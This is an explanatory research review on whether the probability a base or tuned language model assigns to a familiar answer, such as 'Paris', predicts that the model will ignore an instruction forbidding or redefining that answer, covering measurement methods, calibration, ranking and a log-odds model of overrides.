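# Base-model probability of the familiar answer as a warning sign that an instruction will be ignored

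## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take instructions in ordinary language. When an instruction asks for something unusual, a model sometimes gives the answer it would have given without that instruction. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of France? Do not use the word Paris", and the model answers "Paris". It could easily have complied by answering "the city on the Seine" or by saying that the question has no other answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of forbidden words, opens with nearly this prompt.

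"Paris" is about as predictable as an answer can be, and that predictability may be why the instruction gets ignored. If so, one could predict the failure by removing the unusual instruction, measuring the probability of the familiar answer, and flagging the prompt if that probability is high. A more ambitious version takes the probability from the base model, the raw text predictor that developers later turn into an assistant. That version has not been tested directly, and most of the related evidence concerns probabilities from the finished assistant.

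### Next-token prediction and log-probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or sample, so that a token with probability 0.33 comes up about one time in three.

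A base model can answer a question just by predicting the next token. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after that. The probability of "Paris" after a question about the capital of France is also a next-token probability.

Researchers often report the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability and measured in nats, instead of the probability itself. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, and −0.69 means about 50%. In an example from OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It gave the category "Art" a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" −4.278, or 1.39%.

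Logarithms are convenient because many answers are several tokens long. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For example, two tokens with log probabilities of −0.1 and −0.2 give −0.3, or about 74%. The drawback here is that the log scale expands differences between low probabilities and shrinks differences between high ones: 1% and 0.01% are 4.6 nats apart, while 99% and 99.99% are a hundredth of a nat apart. Prompts with a very predictable answer therefore have log probabilities close together just below zero, though their order is the same on either scale.

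### Base models and tuned models

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A base model has gone through only this stage. Instruction tuning then continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, usually by people, and learns to produce the preferred kind. In this report, a "tuned model" is an assistant that has gone through instruction tuning, with or without preference alignment.

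A base model should not be expected to follow instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) note in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that pretraining mainly teaches a model to produce plausible continuations. Given only "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with a second quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are common in text. To get a usable probability for "Paris", we need a prompt that makes the answer the natural next word, such as "The capital of France is". The failure discussed here is therefore a tuned model ignoring an instruction, even where the warning sign comes from the base model.

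### Familiar answers and overrides

The familiar answer is the one a model would habitually give without the unusual instruction, but it is wrong when the instruction is present. An override occurs when the tuned model gives that answer despite the instruction. In the running example, the familiar answer is "Paris", so replying "Paris" is an override. "Lyon" would be a different kind of mistake, because it is geographically wrong but follows the instruction.

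Unusual instructions take several forms. The simplest forbids a word, and another redefines one. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts in which a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The glossary makes "forest" the right answer, while the familiar answer is "hospital". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) uses a prompt with an instruction to read "mouse" as "letter", followed by a sentence about stamping an envelope and mailing something, with a gap at the end. The right answer under that instruction is "mouse", while the familiar answer is "letter".

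A reversed label is the opposite of the normal output. Farajidizaji and Raina give a model a film review and ask for the opposite of its sentiment, so the correct answer for a glowing review is "negative". Similarly, they ask for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, or for twice the answer to a sum.

Unlike the other cases, the altered puzzle contains no explicit instruction to deviate from the familiar answer. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day of departure to Monday. Three days after Friday is Monday, so there is no longer anything to solve, and the horse is now the familiar answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is named after this kind of error, in which a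 model reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits the altered puzzle.

The proposed signal is easier to apply in some of these cases than in others. With a forbidden word, the instruction contains the familiar answer, and deleting one sentence removes the instruction. With a reversed label, someone has to know the true label first or else accept the model's answer under the ordinary instruction. An altered puzzle has no sentence to delete, so someone has to recognise the original riddle and restore its wording. Anyone who can do that for every incoming prompt has already found most of the risky ones.

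A familiar answer counts as an override only if it is wrong under the new conditions, and Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their altered riddles still admitted a clever answer that was logically valid. A model's mistakes can also distort the count. A model that cannot tell a good review from a bad one will sometimes output the opposite label by accident, and so appear to follow the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore compute their failure rate only over examples that the model gets right under the ordinary instruction.

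When outputs are sampled, the same prompt may lead to an override on some runs and not on others, so the outcome is a rate rather than the yes or no that greedy decoding gives. For example, a prompt where "Paris" has a probability of 0.3 may never produce an override under greedy decoding yet still produce one in about three out of ten samples.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The default probability, P0, is the probability of the familiar answer when the prompt leaves out the unusual instruction. In the base model, P0 measures how strongly the training text alone favours "Paris" after a mention of France's capital. In the tuned model, it measures the same preference after instruction tuning, and the two values can differ a good deal. Rana measures P0 on the same tuned model that then receives the instruction.

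The instructed probability, P1, is the tuned model's probability of the familiar answer with the unusual instruction in place. P0 minus P1 is the suppression, the amount by which the instruction lowers the familiar answer's probability. Suppose the base model gives "Paris" 0.85, and the tuned model gives it 0.98 without the instruction and 0.30 with it. The suppression is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Subtracting 0.30 from the base model's 0.85 would give 0.55, which combines the effects of the instruction and the tuning. Suppression can be negative if mentioning the forbidden word makes it more likely.

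P1 is much more closely related to overrides than P0 is. If the answer is a single word and the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, P1 is the chance of an override. P0 is the chance that the model answers "Paris" when "Paris" would have been fine. The next section explains how to compute both in practice, given the various spellings and tokens a word can have.

P0 is useful mainly because it is available earlier than P1. Computing P1 requires the exact wording of the instruction and a run of the tuned model on it, and by then one could almost as easily let the model answer and check the result. P0 depends only on the question, so someone can compute it once for the France question and use it for every instruction that might rule out "Paris", including instructions that nobody has written yet. The base model's P0 is also the same for every assistant built from that base.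 This makes it reusable across assistants, but it also means that P0 can't be used to detect any differences in how well they follow instructions.

### Calibration and ranking power

A score can be good in two ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For overrides, this means that 70% of prompts with a score of 0.7 should end in an override.

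Ranking power is how well a score ranks prompts that end in an override above those that do not, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen override prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without an override. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and random scores would give 0.5.

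Here are four forbidden-word prompts, again with made-up numbers, where the score is P0 and the model answers each prompt once.

| Prompt | Forbidden word | Score (P0) | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is … | Paris | 0.99 | yes |
| A hammer is for driving in … | nails | 0.95 | no |
| At noon the sky is usually … | blue | 0.90 | no |
| A refrigerator keeps food … | cold | 0.85 | no |

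The one override has the highest score, so the ranking is perfect (AUROC is 1), and a threshold of 0.97 would flag only that prompt. But the scores are far too high as probability forecasts, averaging 0.92 when overrides happened a quarter of the time. Taking them at face value and flagging everything above 0.5 would flag all four prompts. Halving every score would bring the average closer to the actual rate without changing the ranking.

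The reverse can also happen. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard case, in which every item gets the same score, equal to the overall rate. If each of the four prompts gets a score of 0.25, the calibration is perfect, since one in four ended in an override. But the score is useless as a flag because it doesn't distinguish that prompt from the other three.

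Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment, because users need to be able to take confidence numbers literally. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use AUROC, which measures ranking, because a signal can rise and fall with the truth even when its scale is off. The second view seems the right starting point for P0. Because P0 is the probability of a different event, the familiar answer without the instruction, there is no reason to expect it to match the override rate, and a mismatch is little evidence against it. Data on past overrides can correct the scale if the ranking is good, but rescaling that preserves the order can't fix a poor ranking.

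### Who would use such a flag

One likely user is a developer checking prompts before release. For example, a company that adds a standing rule against naming a competitor's product could run a few thousand typical customer questions through a model without the rule, then first review those where that name is the most probable answer. Rana similarly recommends estimating P0 before deployment and adding safeguards for prompts where it is high.

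Another is a system that sorts prompts as it runs and sends the risky ones to a filter, another model or a person for a second check. OpenAI's guide describes a similar system for classifying news headlines, in which software accepts the confident classifications and a person reviews the rest. That system triggers a review when the probability is low, whereas a system for overrides would trigger one when the probability of the familiar answer is high.

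The flag is more useful when the failure is harder to spot afterwards. For a forbidden word, a text search of the output catches every violation, so a forecast mainly saves a second attempt. Wang mentions legal texts that give an everyday term a special meaning. If an assistant summarises such a contract and uses the term in its ordinary sense, the summary will still read well and no text search will find the error, so a warning in advance would be far more useful.

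## How the probability of the familiar answer is measured

Computing P0 takes one run of the model and a little arithmetic. The hard part is deciding what to put in the prompt and which outputs to count. The steps below mostly follow the current version of Rana's forbidden-word study, which measures P0 on a tuned model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A base model uses the same arithmetic but needs a different prompt.

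### Finding the familiar answer

Sometimes the tester already knows the familiar answer. Rana took factual questions from Wikidata, a public database, and idioms from a published collection. Each idiom had its last word blanked, so the familiar answer to "A bird in the hand is worth two in the …" is "bush". Rana first built everyday questions from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, but only 46 passed the screening, so a language model wrote new ones.

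Otherwise, one can find the familiar answer by running the model without the unusual instruction, either once with greedy decoding or many times with sampling. This should be done with the tuned model, even if the base model supplies P0, because we are worried about the tuned model's habit. Suppose that, when asked to name a dog breed, the base model leans towards "Labrador" and the tuned model towards "Poodle". If the instruction forbids the usual answer, one should record the base model's probability for "Poodle".

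The choice of test questions can also bias the result. For some categories, Rana had a language model write five questions per target word, then randomly kept one of the acceptable ones. Keeping the question with the highest P0 would have skewed the sample toward high values of the quantity under study.

### Leaving out the instruction

Rana's default prompt reads "Answer with one word", followed by the question. The instructed prompt is the same except for one added sentence that forbids the target word. Keeping "Answer with one word" in both is important because, without it, a tuned model might well begin with "The capital of France is". "Paris" would then have a tiny probability as the first word even though the model is about to produce it.

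Wang also keeps the rest of the prompt the same when testing redefined words. The prompt with the glossary asks for "a word related to" doctor, so the prompt without it uses the same phrase. If the wording changed too, one couldn't tell whether the glossary or the wording had changed the probability.

### Scoring the answer and combining its spellings

To score an answer, the tester appends it to the prompt and records the probability the model assigns to each answer token, given all the text before that token. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the tester supplies the answer instead of letting the model choose one. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact string.

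But a model can write "Paris" in several ways. Rana includes the word as given, in lower case, with a capital first letter and entirely in capitals, each with and without a space in front. The last distinction exists because many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have separate tokens for "Paris" and " Paris". The formula is:

P0 = sum over all spellings of (probability of the spelling's tokens × probability that the word ends there)

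The word ends if the next token does not start with a letter or digit, so a full stop ends it but "ian" does not. The calculation below uses invented numbers for three of the spellings.

| Spelling | Probability of its tokens | Probability that the word ends there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.686 |
| " Paris", with a space in front | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| "PARIS", as the tokens "PAR" and "IS" | 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

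The three products add up to 0.903. Other spellings, such as "paris", would add a little more.

The word-end term makes little difference here, but it can make a large one in other cases. Suppose the question is "What do you call someone who lives in the capital of France?" and the tokenizer splits "Parisian" into "Paris" and "ian". The token "Paris" might then have a probability of 0.95, almost all of it from answers that continue to "Parisian". If the word ends after "Paris" only 1% of the time, the word "Paris" has a probability of about 0.01. Without the word-end term, the score would be 0.95 and would flag an instruction that the model is very unlikely to break. Rana's check for violations looks for the forbidden word as a whole word, so "Parisian" does not count as an override and must not count towards P0 either.

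Linguists who use language models to study reading ran into the same problem. Most tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next token, so a word's own tokens don't mark where it ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, proved that multiplying token probabilities can therefore produce word probabilities that add up to more than 1. In their example, "matron" consists of "mat" and "ron", so it can never be more probable than "mat", even in "I was a … in France".

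*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) derives the correct formula and finds the error in much of the recent literature. Correcting the error in two earlier analyses changed the measurements by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held. The formula multiplies the probability of the answer's tokens by the probability that a new word starts after the answer, much as Rana's does, and then divides by the probability that a new word starts after the prompt. The division matters if the prompt's last word could still be extended, as the "is" in "The capital of France is" could become "isn't". In a chat prompt, the answer begins on a new turn, so there is no unfinished word to correct for.

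### Errors in the first version of Rana's study

The current version of Rana's paper lists errors in the first version, several of which affected P0. The first version counted "Paris", "Paris." and "Paris," as separate spellings and added their probabilities. These overlap, because any output that starts with "Paris." also starts with "Paris". If "Paris" has a probability of 0.55 and a full stop follows it 85% of the time, those two alone add up to 0.55 + 0.47 = 1.02. The code clipped totals above 1 to 1, so an answer the model gives about half the time would have looked certain.

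The first version also fed the prompts to the tuned model without its chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Instruction tuning uses these markers throughout, so without them a tuned model may continue the text instead of responding to it. Its P0 is then neither a proper base-model value nor the value for the assistant people use.

Padding caused another error, this time in the sampled answers. When a program runs prompts of different lengths together, it fills out the shorter ones with dummy tokens. These need to go on the left so that the model continues directly from the end of the question, but the first version did not put them there.

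The paper also reported excluding prompts with a P0 below 0.2, but the code never applied this filter, and a table in the same version showed 1,193 of the 2,500 prompts in that range. The confidence intervals were calculated as if the 40,000 sampled answers were independent, although each prompt produced 16 of them, which tends to make intervals too narrow. The remaining errors concerned the analysis of the model's internal workings. Rana reran everything with corrected code and still found the link between P0 and overrides.

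The new version has two safeguards worth copying. It checks for every prompt that the summed probability of all spellings is at most 1, and it compares P0 with the share of sampled answers that consist of the target word. The first check would have exposed the overlapping spellings. Neither check would necessarily expose a missing chat template, because the samples could come from the same faulty prompt and agree with the faulty score. Detecting that error reliably requires reading the text that goes into the model.

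### Noise between runs

Even correct code does not return exactly the same P0 each time. Rana reports that P0 differed between batches, the groups of prompts that a graphics processor handles together, by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the software may split these sums differently depending on the shape of the batch. The result for one prompt can therefore depend on which other prompts run alongside it.

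The number format also affects the measured probability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the probability of the most likely token varied across batch sizes for four models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the average standard deviation was between 0.002 and 0.005, depending on the model and task. With float16, which is also 16-bit but rounds more finely, it stayed below 0.001.

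Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions through four models in batches of 2 to 16 and recorded every token probability. The noise in these probabilities was considerable between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. That is fairly good news for P0, since the prompts we most want to flag have a P0 near 1.

A typical error of 0.003 hardly matters for a warning flag, but an error of 0.18 could move a prompt across almost any threshold. Running borderline prompts several times, or in 32-bit arithmetic, which uses more memory, would catch most of these cases.

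### Answers of several tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one. Many researchers compensate by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, a method called length normalisation. This is useful for choosing between a short and a long option in a multiple-choice test, but it is wrong for P0.

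If "Ouagadougou", the capital of Burkina Faso, consists of five tokens, the model might give the first a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.99, because hardly anything else can follow. The product is 0.67, which is how often the model would write the word. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.92, which isn't the probability of any event. It is higher because the four nearly certain tokens raise the average.

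Wang uses the sum as the main score and also checks the average for interference, the amount by which a word's familiar meaning reduces the model's preference for the redefined one. Switching from sum to average changed the sign of interference in one of 44 combinations of model and type of redefinition: the tuned Mistral-7B on words redefined as their opposites (from +0.34 to −0.59). The choice therefore rarely changes the direction of Wang's results, though it can when the effect is small.

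Some researchers score only the first token. Rana does this when analyzing the model's internals, and repeats each result on the prompts whose target is a single token. This shortcut is risky for P0, because "New" is the first token of both "New Delhi" and "New York".

### Synonyms

Different words for the same thing also divide the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 can answer "USA", "United States" or "United States of America". Given the options "USA" and "Canada", it gives the higher probability to "USA". If the first option is instead written "U.S. of A.", it gives the higher probability to "Canada", because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A."

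The same rule should decide which synonyms count toward P0 and which outputs later count as overrides. That rule depends on what the instruction forbids. If the instruction forbids only the word "Paris", then "the French capital" is a permitted answer, and its probability should stay out of the sum. If the instruction forbids any mention of the United States, "America" breaks it as much as "USA" does, so P0 should include both. If the instruction reverses the labels, so that the assistant should reply "negative" to a glowing review, "good" is as wrong as "positive" and should also be included.

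*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of the whole group of synonyms minus that of the listed form. If "United States" has 0.50, "USA" 0.25 and "America" 0.10, the group has 0.85, and a score based only on "United States" misses 0.35. In practice, nobody can list every synonym, but if the listed forms already hold 0.90, the missing ones can add at most 0.10 in total. With a P0 of 0.40, the true figure could be much higher, so it helps to check what the model writes the rest of the time.

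Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different remedy for multiple-choice tests. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", which raises the scores of rare wordings. The result measures how much the question increases the answer's probability. This seems a poor fit for P0, because a word the model tends to produce regardless of the question may be the kind it still produces when an instruction calls for a different one.

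### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

An analysis can use P0 as a probability, a log-probability or log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). All three put the prompts in the same order and so give the same AUROC, but the choice of scale affects fitted curves, averages over several wordings and differences between values.

| Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
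| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

Log-odds clearly separate 0.99 from 0.999 and 0.01 from 0.001. Plain probability barely separates either pair, and log-probability clearly separates only the low pair. This matters because predictable questions tend to have extreme values. In Rana's corrected set, about three-quarters of the prompts have a P0 below 0.2 or above 0.8.

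How strong suppression looks depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose one instruction lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.90, and another lowers that of "blue" from 0.55 to 0.46. Both drops are 0.09. In log-odds, the first is 2.4 and the second is 0.36, so the first instruction had a much stronger effect relative to how strongly the model favored the familiar answer. Rana reports suppression as a difference in probabilities, which can make an instruction look weak because P0 was close to 1.

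Log-odds magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. A change from 0.998 to 0.999 shifts them by 0.7, about as much as a change from 0.50 to 0.67. If the code has clipped a total to 1, its log-odds are infinite. Plain probability is good enough for ranking prompts and is the easiest to explain. When fitting a curve, it would make sense to try both and see which predicts overrides better.

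### The familiar answer alone, or its lead over the right one

P0 uses only the familiar answer's probability. Wang measures the familiar answer's lead over the instructed answer on a prompt without the redefinition, as log P(familiar) − log P(instructed). If the familiar answer "hospital" has a probability of 0.10 after "a word related to doctor is" and the instructed answer "forest" has a probability of 0.00001, the lead is 9.2 nats.

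The lead describes the contest more completely, since the model has to raise the probability of "forest" as well as lower that of "hospital". But it combines both probabilities in one number. If "forest" had a probability of 0.0000001, the lead would grow to 13.8 nats even if "hospital" were no more likely. A prompt can therefore have a large lead because the habit is strong or because the instruction asks for a very unlikely word, and either may well cause overrides.

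Subtraction can also remove errors that affect both terms. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for factual claims, comparing a claim's probability under a prompt that describes true statements with its probability under one that describes false statements. Anything that makes the claim's wording generally likely or unlikely tends to cancel. Wang's difference compares two words under the same prompt, so an error specific to the word "forest" remains.

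The lead isn't well defined for a forbidden word, because there is no single right answer to subtract. Log-odds come closest, since they compare "Paris" with everything else the model might write. The lead also depends on the instruction, so unlike P0 it has to be measured again for each one.

### Prompting a base model

A base model has no chat format, so the tester has to write a text in which the familiar answer comes next. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The simplest is an unfinished sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of". The second is the same prompt written as a question, followed by "A:". The third puts a solved example first, such as the same question about Madrid with the answer "Spain".

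Different prompt formats can give different values of P0. "The capital of France is" might continue with "located" or "a", which takes probability away from "Paris" without being a rival answer. Solved examples reduce this loss because they show that a short answer should follow. But the examples may also push the model towards certain answers, so any test should use the same ones for all its prompts. A space at the end of the prompt can also change P0. After "A:", the natural next token is " Paris", which includes the space. After "A: ", the space is already there, so the model has to use a token it would rarely use in that position.

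For questions with a fixed set of answers, the tester can list the options as A, B and so on and compare the probabilities of the letters. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) do this and divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. In their example, the letters for "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, so "yes" gets 25%. The 25% doesn't show that the two letters together hold only 4% of the probability, and that the model would nearly always have written something else. Anyone who uses this method for P0 should therefore record the total as well. Plečko and colleagues also average over different orders of the options, since some models favour particular positions.

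There is less evidence on how much the wording shifts P0. Wang presented the same redefinitions as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a technical convention and a definition for one passage. The average interference ranged from 1.75 nats for the technical convention to 3.15 for the game rule. Interference is not the same quantity as P0, but a nearly twofold difference is a good reason not to rely on a single phrasing. Srey and colleagues average their scores over five pairs of paraphrases, and researchers could do the same for P0 and report the spread with the average.

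Wording also complicates comparisons between the base and tuned models. If the base model completes a sentence while the tuned model answers in its chat format, the difference between their P0 values reflects the format as well as the tuning. Testing the tuned model on the base model's plain text as well can separate the two effects. Wang's prompts all end mid-sentence, which suits a base model, and Wang tested 11 models, including both base and tuned ones.

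Wagner and Abend argue more broadly that token probabilities are a poor guide to the probability of events in the world, because they reflect what people write. They cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that they are yellow. This is less of a problem for P0, since an override is itself a piece of text. But a high P0 shows only that an answer is habitual, not that the model has good grounds for it.

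### Who can compute it

Measuring the base-model version of P0 requires running the base model. Several developers have published base and tuned models in pairs. Wang used such pairs from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, and Plečko and colleagues also tested both base and tuned models. Other developers publish only the tuned model, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. For a closed assistant such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, only the company can run the base model.

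The tuned model's P0 is somewhat easier to get. Anyone with suitable hardware can score any answer if the model's weights are published. For a closed model, the provider has to return token probabilities, which varies by model. OpenAI's 2023 guide shows how to request them, but Plečko and colleagues report that the closed models in their study, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did not provide them. Interfaces that return probabilities usually do so only for the tokens the model wrote and a few alternatives. This is often enough for P0, because a familiar answer is likely to be among them, but rarer spellings may be missing.

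If a model's probabilities aren't available at all, one can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Plečko and colleagues considered this too expensive for their benchmark, since even 100 samples per question leave an uncertainty of about 0.1, which by the usual formula is the margin on either side of an estimate near 0.5. The margin is smaller near 1, but if all 100 answers are "Paris", the true probability could still be 0.97 or 0.9999. Counting can therefore identify questions with a strong habitual answer, but it can't rank the strongest ones.

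## Why a probable familiar answer should be hard to override

The simplest model of an override is a contest between two answers, the familiar one and the one the instruction asks for. Without the unusual instruction, the familiar answer has a certain lead, the difference in log-probabilities that Wang measures. This lead is also the log-odds of the familiar answer against the instructed one. The model assumes that adding the instruction shifts the lead by some amount s, the instruction's push:

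lead with the instruction = lead without it + s

An instruction that works at all has a negative s. If the reply is always one of the two answers, the probability of an override is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is measured with the instruction present, so a lead of 0 means an even chance. Here are three invented prompts with a push of −5 nats.

| Familiar answer, no instruction (P0) | Instructed answer, no instruction | Lead without the instruction | Lead with it | Override probability |
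|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 | −2.7 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.3 | −2.7 | 0.06 |

P0 alone is not enough to predict the risk for these prompts. It looks like a good warning sign when only the top two rows are compared, but the bottom row has the same P0 as the top one and a far lower risk, because the instructed word is the natural runner-up instead of a word that nobody would expect there.

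P0 sets a minimum for the lead. Probabilities add up to 1, so the instructed answer can have at most 1 − P0, and the lead is at least 2.2 nats when P0 is 0.9, 4.6 when it is 0.99 and 6.9 when it is 0.999. P0 doesn't set a similar maximum. Even when P0 is only 0.3, the lead is 12.6 nats if the instructed answer has a probability of one in a million. In this model, a very high P0 is therefore a good reason to worry that the instruction will be ignored, but that can also happen when P0 is moderate.

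Forbidding a word is the favourable case because any other answer complies, so the familiar answer's lead is the log-odds of P0. With the same push of −5, the probability that the model still gives the familiar answer is 0.06 when P0 is 0.9, 0.40 when it is 0.99 and 0.87 when it is 0.999. Most of the risk lies at high values of P0 that hardly differ as plain probabilities.

This argument uses the tuned model's lead. If we use the base model's lead instead, s has to include any change tuning made to the lead as well as the effect of the instruction.

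### What the signal needs from the push

If s is the same for every prompt, adding it doesn't change the order of the prompts, so ranking them by lead is perfectly accurate. Under greedy decoding with a push of −5, a prompt ends in an override exactly when its lead is above 5. Sampling makes individual outcomes partly random, but prompts with a higher lead still have a higher probability of override.

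If the push s varies from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the lead, the lead ranks prompts less accurately. The accuracy falls as the pushes vary more widely relative to the leads. If both follow bell curves, the lead correctly orders about 85% of random pairs of prompts when the pushes vary half as much as the leads, 75% when they vary equally, and about 65% when the pushes vary twice as much.

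The worst case for the ranking is when the strength of the instruction's push depends on the familiar answer. The ranking holds as long as each extra nat of the familiar answer's lead strengthens the push by less than one nat. It reverses if each extra nat strengthens the push by more than that.

Priming could cause such a reversal, because an instruction that names a word may make the word more likely. Suppose someone asks for a French city. "Paris" has a lead of 6 over all other answers, and forbidding it gives a push of −7, so its override probability is 0.27. "Nantes" has a lead of −3, or a P0 of about 0.05. If naming "Nantes" in the instruction raises its probability more than the prohibition lowers it, and the net push is +4, its override probability is 0.73. A flag based on P0 would pick the "Paris" prompt, although the model is more likely to ignore the instruction in the "Nantes"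 prompt. Rana measured such increases in the forbidden word's probability, mostly at low P0, and also found that suppression differs widely between prompts with a similar P0, so s is not constant.

### Why the terms might add

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) by a factor for how much better that hypothesis explains the evidence than its rival does, to get the odds afterward. On the log scale the multiplication becomes addition, where the lead without the instruction corresponds to the prior and s corresponds to the evidence.

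Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide some direct support for this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked the tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say, after giving it up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for instance as a psychopath. They also shifted the prior by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The effects of the examples and the steering added up on the log-odds scale. A formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

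The probability of an in-character answer changed slowly at first, then quickly around 0.5, then levelled off. Addition on the log-odds scale predicts this pattern.

The experiment used long runs of examples, though, whereas an override involves a single instruction. It also changed the prior by steering rather than by comparing questions with different habitual answers. It therefore supports adding the terms but gives little evidence about whether s is similar across questions, which it must be for a flag to work.

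Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use the same sum, plus a noise term, to infer a model's prior from its outputs. They gave small tuned models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. The strings carried no evidence for any shift, but the models clearly favoured some. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a single one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Because there was no evidence to combine with the prior, the experiment does not test its assumption that the two add.

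### Probable outputs on tasks with one right answer

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, provides much of the case for expecting habits to persist. It argues that a system built to predict text will lean towards probable text even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). If only one output fits the input, as when decoding a cipher, the first factor is zero for all the others, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained model only approximates the first factor, so several outputs keep some probability, and P(output) then favours the common ones.

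The best-known test uses rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, the figures were 97% and 53%. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a larger gap from the same line of work. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, a number people write less often.

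McCoy and colleagues estimated the probability of each sentence with GPT-2, an early base model, and these estimates predicted the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both tuned models. So a base model's probabilities can help predict a tuned model's errors, even when the tuned model was made from a different base model. However, the sentences ranged from news prose to word salad, and almost any language model would rank those in the same order, whereas ranking "Paris" against "nails" requires a finer distinction.

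Another test in the same study comes closer to an override. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, then encoded the result and asked the models to decode it. Both models gave the expected word more often than the correct one. For example, when the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". It also replaced "otters" with "others" in a sentence about collaboration.

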